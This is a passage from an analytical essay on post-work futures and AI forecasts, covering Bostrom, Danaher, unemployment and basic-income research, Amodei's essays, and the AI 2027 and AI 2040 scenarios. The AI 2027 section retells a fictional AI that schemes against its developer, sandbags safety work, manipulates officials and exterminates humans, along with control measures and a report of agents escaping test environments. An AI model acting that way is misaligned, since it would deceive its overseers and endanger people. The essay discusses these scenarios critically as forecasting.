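Bostrom tests such cases against the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are all redundant would fail that test. Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which they could do better than we can. Hammerton finds this view plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh a loss of meaning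 against a gain in pleasure, which we would need to know to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. In one of the reviews collected in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the reviewer complains that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and avoids specific predictions.

### Danaher's case for games

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, gives a definite answer in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that we should hurry the end of paid work and spend much of our lives playing games. He sets out the philosophical case in a book chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019).

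Danaher objects to the system of work, though he doesn't deny that many people enjoy their jobs. In this system, employers have a great deal of power over workers, jobs are increasingly insecure, and people spend much of their free time on staying employable. He thinks that taking a job makes sense for each person but the overall result is bad for most of them, and that technology is making it worse, for instance by helping employers monitor staff.

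But the machines that free people from bad jobs would also take over science and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. One possible solution is for humans to merge with machines so they can keep up. Danaher rejects this because the technology may not arrive in time, and because people who could keep up might have to go back to work. He prefers to leave those goals to the machines and withdraw into games, family and friendship.

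He borrows his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has a goal (in golf, getting the ball into the hole), rules that forbid the most efficient means (you must use a club), and players who accept the rules because they want to play. Danaher adds that the outcome must be trivial, so that winning doesn't cure anyone or pay the rent, but the skills and friendships that players gain are still real.

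Bostrom's best argument is about craft. A master carpenter works for love of doing the job well, but the need to sell tables pushes carpenters towards cheaper and quicker methods. Without that pressure, they could devote themselves to the craft. The argument is convincing for chess but less so for carpentry, because part of the satisfaction of making a table is that a family will eat at it for thirty years. A carpenter who knows the family could have had a better table for nothing loses some of that satisfaction, unless the family particularly wanted a table made by a friend.

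Danaher also argues that withdrawing may become a duty. If self-driving cars are safer, it is wrong to put others at risk by insisting on driving, and the same could become true of surgery or research. This is a strong argument for letting machines operate, but it doesn't show that the retired surgeon's new life is as good as the old one.

Suits made the stronger claim that a life of games is the ideal of existence. As Danaher presents it, Suits reasoned that people could play all the time only if they had already eliminated want and suffering. But then the absence of suffering would be what makes their world good, and they might be just as well off singing or doing nothing. Yorke (2018) objects that Suits's utopia depends on a culture without practical needs, which we can't imagine from our present position. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), discusses this as the charge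 that the utopia is unintelligible. This objection is a serious problem for the claim that the games utopia is the best possible life. Danaher could rely on the weaker claim that people would enjoy it, and football and chess are enough evidence for that.

In a review of Danaher's *Automation and Utopia*, Pitts points out that Danaher favours a basic income but says little about how to stop the owners of virtual worlds from exploiting the people who live in them.

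### People who have stopped working

The most famous study of life without work is discouraging. Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team studied the village in the winter of 1931–32. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the team collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families. Lazarsfeld adds that they used diaries, the accounts of the co-operative shops and denunciations to the police.

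The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. According to an essay on the study quoted in The Dish's *Why Work Matters* (2007), clubs declined and loans from the town library fell by half in two years. In a summary by the psychologist Oeser, 88 out of 100 men carried no watch. The researchers classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned, and 8% as broken. In the broken families, the parents were apathetic and no longer looked after the children.

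These people were also poor, and their health was getting worse. But borrowing a book costs almost nothing, so poverty probably isn't the whole explanation. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. A football club can provide most of these, though it is harder to believe that others depend on you when the outcome is trivial.

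In 2020, Austrian officials began the opposite experiment in the same place, a programme that guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) found that the programme improved participants' economic and non-economic well-being, but not their physical health. This suggests that work still does people good in a modern welfare state, at least where most of their neighbours have jobs.

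Unemployed people may suffer partly because others expect them to work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. This is encouraging for a post-work society, where nobody would be expected to have one.

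Research on ordinary retirement gives mixed results. Using a survey that follows about 20,000 older Americans, Aspen Gorry and colleagues found that retiring raised life satisfaction within four years and improved health later. But Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, when many claim a pension and stop work. Retirees have also had a career, which people born into a post-work society would never have.

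Lottery winners can be younger, and chance decides who wins. Guido Imbens and colleagues studied about 500 people who had played the Massachusetts lottery, which paid its big prizes in yearly instalments, much like a basic income. For each dollar of prize money they received a year, winners earned about 11 cents less from work. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

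### What the cash trials found

In the United States, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and so did their partners. The share of recipients working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received, which is fairly close to the result for Massachusetts. In the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, Vivalt compared the findings to studies of lottery winners.

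Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The money had no significant effect on whether people completed a degree, though younger recipients may have pursued more education. Danaher wrote in 2019 that people in basic income experiments invest in improving themselves and their families, but this trial only weakly supports that claim. Recipients reported higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but by the second they were no happier.

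OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the money made recipients rate work as more important for individuals and for society. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* adds that the trial began during the pandemic, when unemployment was very high. Both groups worked more as jobs came back, but recipients increased their hours by less.

A payment of $12,000 a year is too little for most Americans to live on, and it would be rash to give up a career for money that stops after three years. The charity GiveDirectly has promised every adult in some Kenyan villages twelve years of payments. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in work there after two years. But the payments are about 75 cents a day, so people still need to earn a living.

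Even giving a thousand people a large income for life wouldn't reproduce a post-work society, because their friends would still be working during the week. In survey data from about half a million Americans, Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed people feel much better at weekends. Their mood improves almost as much as workers' does, although they have no job to take a break from. Free time seems to be more enjoyable when other people have it too, so all of these studies except perhaps the Kenyan one may underestimate how pleasant it would be for everyone to stop working.

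Lottery winners and retirees could also give too optimistic a picture of life without work. They live among schools, clubs and cities that exist partly because other people work, and they learned to read and keep appointments in a society that expected them to get a job. They can still be useful, by caring for a relative or repairing a neighbour's roof. Nobody has experienced deep redundancy, so no study has tested it.

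### Whether anyone would hang out

The programmer Fernando Borretti makes the pessimistic case in his essay *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (October 2026). He argues that AI undermines all three conditions for a life of hanging out: there are other people to meet, they want to spend time with you, and you want to spend time with them.

He begins with how people meet. As a teenager he made friends in online chatrooms where he asked for help installing Linux. Today he would ask an AI. Universities and offices also bring people together, but he thinks both, and perhaps cities too, would have no purpose in a world without work. His own generation can rely on the friends it made before AI, but its children won't have any such friends.

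Time with neighbours will also have to compete with endless entertainment made to suit each person. Borretti notes that many people already go to work and then watch TikTok, and expects that once they no longer have jobs "they will just watch TikTok". Neighbours may also be poor company, since people who have never struggled with anything or learned a skill won't have much to say.

Borretti is probably right about communities in which people meet because they need help. New questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, have fallen by more than 90% since ChatGPT appeared. Chess clubs are different, because a machine can't replace a human opponent for players who want one. This partly supports Danaher, whose games would give people a reason to meet that doesn't depend on being useful. The weekend effect also counts against Borretti, since people evidently still value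 company when they are free at the same time.

His argument about later generations is harder to answer. Long lives would make the problem worse if people made no new friends. Someone who started with twenty friends and lost 3% of them a year would have about four left after fifty years and one after a century. Making no new friends is a strong assumption, though. Children with no career ahead of them could still meet at school, and parents might keep sending them there for the company even if exam results no longer mattered.

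Bostrom is less sure that replacing friends with machines would be bad. He suggests that the disgust many of us feel at the idea could come from upbringing, and that some AI companions might be conscious and better at friendship than most people. If so, a survey could confirm all of Borretti's predictions about human company without showing whether anyone had lost something important.

Researchers could test much of the rest. They could pay every adult in one town enough to live on for life, and compare its friendships, clubs and school results with those of similar towns over twenty years. Paying 10,000 adults $40,000 each would cost $400 million a year. Researchers could also track which communities survive as AI surpasses their members, and whether young people who rely on AI for advice make fewer friends. They could not learn from such studies whether Peer has a good life, because he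 would report complete satisfaction with making chair legs.

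## Amodei's two essays: benefits in one, risks in the other

Bostrom's utopians have already conquered disease. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers how AI might get people to that point, and how quickly. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on what could go wrong, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essays share an author and a starting assumption about AI, so comparing them is a fairly good test of whether risks get more detail than benefits.

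Amodei assumes there will be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can work alone for weeks. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff. In 2024 Amodei thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, but in August 2026 Claude still led only about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development. The first essay's forecasts begin when this AI arrives, and most cover the next 5 to 10 years.

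### What holds back a country of geniuses

Amodei rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking of each task how much extra intelligence would help. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains little from an eleventh pilot. Similarly, once intelligence is plentiful, progress depends on whatever is still scarce. He lists five possible limits:

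- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, however clever the biologist.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, far more computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can delay a technology that works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

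Some of these limits weaken over time. AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a test on cells that replaces the mouse. To make a forecast, Amodei identifies the limits in a field, considers which ones intelligence could get around, and estimates the speed-up that remains. Like Epoch AI's test with a billion expert AIs, this method doesn't require knowing how a superintelligence thinks.

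### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that human constraints become important once clinical trials begin. He still expects a large speed-up, because he thinks more than half of all progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

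Amodei takes such delays as evidence that cleverer researchers could have made the discoveries sooner. He adds that the same few people make several of them, often with little money, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or funding. Many of the discoveries are also independent of each other, so AI could work on them in parallel. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others and they won't all work the first time.

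A tenfold increase in discoveries could produce less than a tenfold increase in progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and AI speeds up only those. If the other half comes from separate work that continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs a discovery followed by an equally long period of ordinary work, such as testing, progress is only 1.8 times as fast, and a decade would bring 18 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei believes that the rest of the work in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, so his forecast depends heavily on how quickly that work can follow.

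Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small effects do take far more patients to detect. If half of the patients with some cancer survive for a year, researchers need about 3,100 patients to show reliably that a drug raises that share to 55%, but only about 40 if the drug raises it to 90%.

But they still have to wait a year to see who survives. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for covid in nine months. Covid was unusually easy to study because it was spreading so fast that 170 people in the main Pfizer trial caught it within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, begins 15 or 20 years before its symptoms. If a preventive drug works only when people take it that early, a trial that waits for symptoms would last longer than the entire period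 Amodei's forecast covers.

Researchers could save time by measuring a biological marker instead of waiting for symptoms, and Amodei hopes to find reliable markers of ageing. But markers can be misleading. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared the brain of a protein suspected of causing the disease, though there was no clear evidence that it helped patients. Its maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

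Amodei's cancer forecast also exceeds the trend he cites for it. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, infers that humans would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take 148 years to fall by 95%.

Amodei also extends the twentieth-century trend in life expectancy, which nearly doubled, to predict that lifespans will double to about 150. He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas another doubling would require slowing ageing. He adds that even if scientists succeeded, they might not know it within ten years.

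### Drugs and promises since the essay

AI-discovered drugs have done better in early trials than in later ones. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 succeeded, about average. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI was already good at designing molecules and no better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

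Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021. Results from a 12-week trial in 71 patients appeared in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose. Testing had already taken more than twice as long as design, and larger trials were still needed.

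Other companies have had mixed results. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer-term data showed no lasting benefit. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in large late-stage trials that year, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

Amodei has become more optimistic in public. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may provide a new way to edit genes. If it does, it is the kind of discovery Amodei's argument relies on, but his forecast requires about ten a year.

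In a November video for people considering buying Anthropic's shares, Amodei made a stronger prediction, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (quoted in Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). That date roughly fits his 2024 essay, but he was more careful there. He thought some rare cancers might persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse, and he predicted only better treatment for heart disease. In another video he gave a vaguer date, "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly", which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (2026).

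Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the forecast in the investor video impossible. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, found it appealing but unlikely, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026). Ricks said that large gaps remain in our knowledge of biology, that randomised trials in humans are still the bottleneck, and that he expects steady, gradual progress. The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) reports that Lilly is nevertheless working with small biotech companies to use AI in drug discovery.

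Amodei's list of limits includes everything Ricks mentions, so they mostly disagree about how long a round of research and testing has to take. AI can make five attempts at a disease in a decade if each round takes two years, but only two if each takes five. Ricks has much more experience of running trials than Amodei, but not with AI as capable as Amodei describes.

Amodei's forecast for mental illness is his weakest. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, calls it "absolute fantasy". Amodei suggests four approaches: drugs and genetics, devices that measure and alter brain circuits, lessons from artificial neural networks, and better therapy. But nobody knows what causes most mental illnesses, and Amodei says he isn't an expert on them.

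### From medicine to meaning

Amodei gets less specific as he moves away from medicine, though he still gives numbers for economic development. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because some measures, such as releasing mosquitoes that can't carry a disease, need only a few central decisions. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half the growth coming from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years.

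At 20% growth a year, his starting figure of $2,000 would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income is roughly $13,000 per person, so catching up would take slightly more than the full ten years, and longer if the population grew. Amodei recognises that corruption and weak institutions are serious obstacles, but he doesn't explain how an AI adviser would get a corrupt finance ministry to follow its advice.

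Amodei gives no dates or quantities for peace and governance, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Within countries, he suggests, AI could help courts be more consistent and help people claim public services they are entitled to. He calls these domestic proposals "somewhat vague ideas".

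The section on work and meaning is brief, which Amodei explains as "a sign of a lack of clear answers". He expects people to find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, much as he enjoys video games without being the best at them. He finds it harder to say how people would get an income, and mentions a basic income and an economy in which AI systems give resources to people.

The detail runs out partly because of his method, which is to ask what limits progress. That works well when people agree on the goal, such as fewer deaths from malaria. It is much less useful for deciding how a society should share its income, because people disagree about what would count as progress.

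### Five risks and their remedies

*The Adolescence of Technology* covers five kinds of risk and suggests remedies for each:

| Risk | How it could happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns against people | training gives it strange or destructive aims | better training, inspection of its inner workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
| People use AI for mass destruction | it guides an untrained person through making a biological weapon | filters on AI answers, screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines |
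| Somebody uses AI to seize power | drone armies, mass surveillance, personal propaganda | no advanced chips for China, AI for democracies' defence, limits on how they use it at home |
| AI disrupts the economy | jobs disappear faster than people can adapt, and wealth concentrates | better data, philanthropy, higher taxes on the rich |
| Rapid progress has side effects | people become dependent on AI or lose their sense of purpose | mostly help from trustworthy AI |

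Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. Some are very practical. Amodei reports that the filters against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors will save money by leaving them out. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. The remedy for side effects is much weaker, because it assumes that people have already built AI they can trust.

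### Which essay is more specific

In the risk essay, Amodei is much more specific about the people and institutions involved. He ranks those who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He also names laws in California and New York that he supports. In the benefits essay, he seldom says who would run the trials, pay for the treatments or change the rules.

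Amodei explains mechanisms better in the benefits essay, at least for biology. In the risks essay, he says AI might turn against people because it imitates the rebellious machines in science fiction, takes a moral principle to an extreme, or concludes that it is playing a video game. He doesn't choose between these possibilities, and writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". That is reasonable if many different failures are possible, but he leaves out the steps by which an AI with strange aims would cause a catastrophe. He is clearer about biological weapons, though he withholds the technical details.

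The risk essay is no more specific about dates than the benefits essay, which places most benefits in the same window of 5 to 10 years. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he gives no date for a biological attack, a seizure of power or a loss of control. Neither essay puts its main events in order, though the argument about biology implies that new tools come before cures.

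Both essays contain plenty of numbers but few details of daily life. In the first, Amodei imagines spending a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain. In the second, he imagines an AI that constantly watches someone and tells them what to do and say.

Amodei gives more thought to signs of trouble in the risk essay. He wants AI companies to publish their models' bad behaviour, economists to track job losses as they happen, and governments to pass stricter laws if the evidence of danger gets stronger, though he doesn't say how strong it would have to be. The benefits essay has no such plan, but it implies that its forecast would be failing if powerful AI had been available for five years and biologists were still making about one discovery a year as important as CRISPR.

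This comparison only partly supports the complaint that risks get more detail, because Amodei describes the possible catastrophes less precisely than the cures. Most of the extra detail in the risk essay concerns who is dangerous and what governments and companies should do now.

### Why he wrote them

In the first essay, Amodei gives four reasons why he usually talks about risks. Market forces will bring many of the benefits, but people can change how large the risks are. Companies that praise AI sound like propagandists, and their leaders can sound like prophets. Talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off. He wrote about the benefits anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He presents the second essay as an attempt to wake people up and begin drawing up a battle plan.

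Both messages also suit his company. Quartz observed that the risk essay "also reads as a positioning statement", since it presents Anthropic as the AI company that worries in public. In August 2026 Anthropic was telling potential investors that its work in health and biology would improve public opinion of AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting something you have already invested in, but the November video looks a lot like that.

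He also has a personal motive. Singh (2026) reports in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father. The essay is the better guide to what he has reason to expect, because a forecast aimed at investors deserves more suspicion than one that includes its own objections, even if he may well believe everything in the video.

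### What a cure would leave unanswered

In August Amodei conceded that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their big promises, and that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his solution: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce advances and are still among the least trusted businesses.

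In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) doubts that even a cure would relieve people's main fear, that machines will make them unnecessary. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Other polling found that Americans strongly prefer a response that creates good jobs to one that provides income support. Teslo concludes that people want status, belonging and control from work as well as pay. Teslo thinks AI's supporters talk about cancer because modern societies know how to value health and comfort but have become much less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose.

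The polls are weaker evidence than Teslo suggests, because people might also prefer jobs because they doubt that a government would keep paying them. Teslo is still right that a cancer drug doesn't help someone feel less useless. It doesn't follow that anyone should give up the drug, and Teslo leaves open whether people face that choice. Amodei doesn't claim that cures would solve the problem of purpose, but he offers far more on cures than on purpose.

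Torres makes the more serious accusation that Amodei promises cures to hide a transhumanist aim of replacing humanity with supposedly superior posthumans. Torres's main evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about "biological freedom", in which people gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Torres considers the phrase a less strange-sounding name for "morphological freedom", a term Max More's Extropians used for the right to transform one's own body.

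Amodei's essay fits the usual definition of transhumanism. Besides biological freedom, he hopes for better cognitive abilities and for lives that last as long as people want. He also admits to avoiding a "sci-fi" tone because it puts readers off, which supports Torres's case that he chooses his words to make radical ideas sound ordinary. But he has hardly hidden these hopes, since he published them in an essay anyone can read. Neither essay shows much sign that he wants to replace humanity. He expects mind uploading to take longer than his 5 to 10 years, and in the risk essay he writes that uploads carry risks he finds "disquieting" and that attempts to make people smarter could also make them unstable.

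Torres has a better case about the investor video, where Amodei named four diseases that almost everyone wants to cure, because people who want the cures may not want the rest. In the essay, Amodei treats refusal of the new technologies mainly as a problem, since those who refuse could fall further and further behind and become an underclass. He thinks forcing them would be wrong, and suggests improving their understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI.

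## AI 2027 and AI 2040: one team describes a catastrophe and a success

Amodei arranged his essays by topic, whereas the AI Futures Project, run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes dated stories in which each event has to follow from earlier ones. Its best-known story, AI 2027, has an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, while in its latest, AI 2040, people get cures for most diseases and a very large income. Several of the same people worked on both, so any difference in detail probably comes more from the futures they describe than from who wrote them.

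Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in 2021. He got many things wrong but foresaw American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.

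### How the catastrophe happens

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, its models make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could. This rises to 3 times as fast in January 2027, 10 times by June and 50 times by September, when the company makes about a year of progress every week. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its research only quadruples in speed because it doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments.

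Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, so its rival in China is never far behind and OpenBrain is afraid to pause. In March, OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. This makes them smarter, but people can no longer follow their reasoning. Training also rewards answers that look good, and outside a few subjects where answers can be checked, nobody can tell these from honest ones. By September, a model called Agent-4 has its own goals and is secretly working against OpenBrain.

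Researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Somebody leaks their memo about this to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins over Washington by giving excellent advice. Officials already want to believe it, so it doesn't need magical powers of persuasion. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other that looks like a peace treaty between their countries. Robots fill special economic zones, then much of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in the way and kills them with biological weapons.

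AI 2027 covers 2027 month by month, but it gives 2028, 2029 and 2030 one entry each and describes the killing of humans in about a paragraph. Kaveh's complaint that such scenarios hurry over the killing is fair here. The lack of detail weakens the scenario less than it might, because by 2030 the AI already controls the factories and much of the military. The events of 2027 matter more to whether the story is plausible, because humans could still have switched the AI off then.

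### The good ending was harder to write

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, and researchers question them separately about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The government makes up for this by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that seems to be on its side, and people eventually settle the solar system.

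This outcome takes a good deal of luck. Researchers find a training method that gives the AI the right aims about two months after they start again. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world but hold back, partly because they don't trust their allies. When the superintelligence arrives, some researchers beg for more time to check it but don't get it. The authors say they don't recommend this path.

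In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the good ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". This is weaker evidence than it seems that good futures are hard to describe, because the team chose the good ending's outcome in advance but let the bad ending go wherever seemed most likely. Both endings also start in October 2027, when a hostile AI already handles the company's cybersecurity. A fairer test would also include trying to reach a disaster from a safe situation.

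### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The authors considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends. Events have now tested many of these:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI scores 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks | 44% in August 2025, 66% in November |
| Mid-2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | about 75% in August, 81% in November |
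| Early 2026: 80% on OSWorld | about 73% in February |
| During 2025: AI companies' revenues triple | OpenAI's annual rate rose from about $6 billion to over $20 billion |
| Late 2025: the leading company has 2 gigawatts of computing | OpenAI reported about 1.9 |
| Data-centre spending reaches $400 billion a year | four big technology companies spent about $410 billion on all capital projects in 2025 |
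| Early 2026: the leading company is worth $1 trillion | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Mid-2026: China starts merging its companies' AI research | the companies were still competing in late 2026 |

(The $410 billion is from Tom's Hardware and covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.)

The forecasts about money and electricity were largely accurate, apart from the $1 trillion figure. AI systems reached the predicted test scores some months late. In early 2026 the team reviewed its measurable forecasts and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman programmer forecast for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

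But 2026 seems to have gone faster. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies that algorithms are improving about 2.6 times as fast as they would without AI. The scenario's figure is 2 times for the end of 2026 and 3 times for January 2027. METR's range is wide enough that the match could be a coincidence, but the forecast doesn't seem to have failed.

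In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its model might be able to escape and hack into other servers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed real cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

None of this is much evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people. Someone could predict data-centre spending perfectly and still be wrong about Agent-4's aims. The authors were also less sure of the date than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

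### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks governments should do. It calls this Plan A. The team doesn't expect governments to carry it out, but does claim to predict what would happen if they did. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and leaders act only just in time:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
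- **Early 2030s:** Both countries raise the permitted level of AI together, in data centres that each can inspect.
- **Mid-2030s:** They pause when AI is about as capable as the top human experts.
- **2040:** They give well-tested AIs some of the powers of government, and superintelligence follows.

Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

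*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the agreement could work between countries that expect each other to cheat. (Alexander wrote a little of *AI 2040* but isn't a listed author.) Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can track every new chip. They can find most of the old ones through sales records and large data centres' heavy electricity use. The team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5%.

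The missing 1.5% would let a country with ten million chips hide 150,000, enough for a serious secret project. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an AI capable of overpowering the other side. That is one reason the team doesn't plan to wait much longer than 2040. Another is that treaties expire or collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous project would need less and less equipment.

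Companies would publish all their AI research, so nobody could build a secret lead and dozens of companies could catch up with the best. The United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the agreement collapsed. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

The plan is designed to work during the pause even if the AIs are untrustworthy. Companies keep them in guarded data centres with limited outside connections. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, people check anything suspicious, and testers keep looking for weaknesses. The team accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The pause is meant to give millions or billions of contained AIs time to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims people intend, before anyone builds an AI that nobody could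 contain.

### A dividend of $1.6 million

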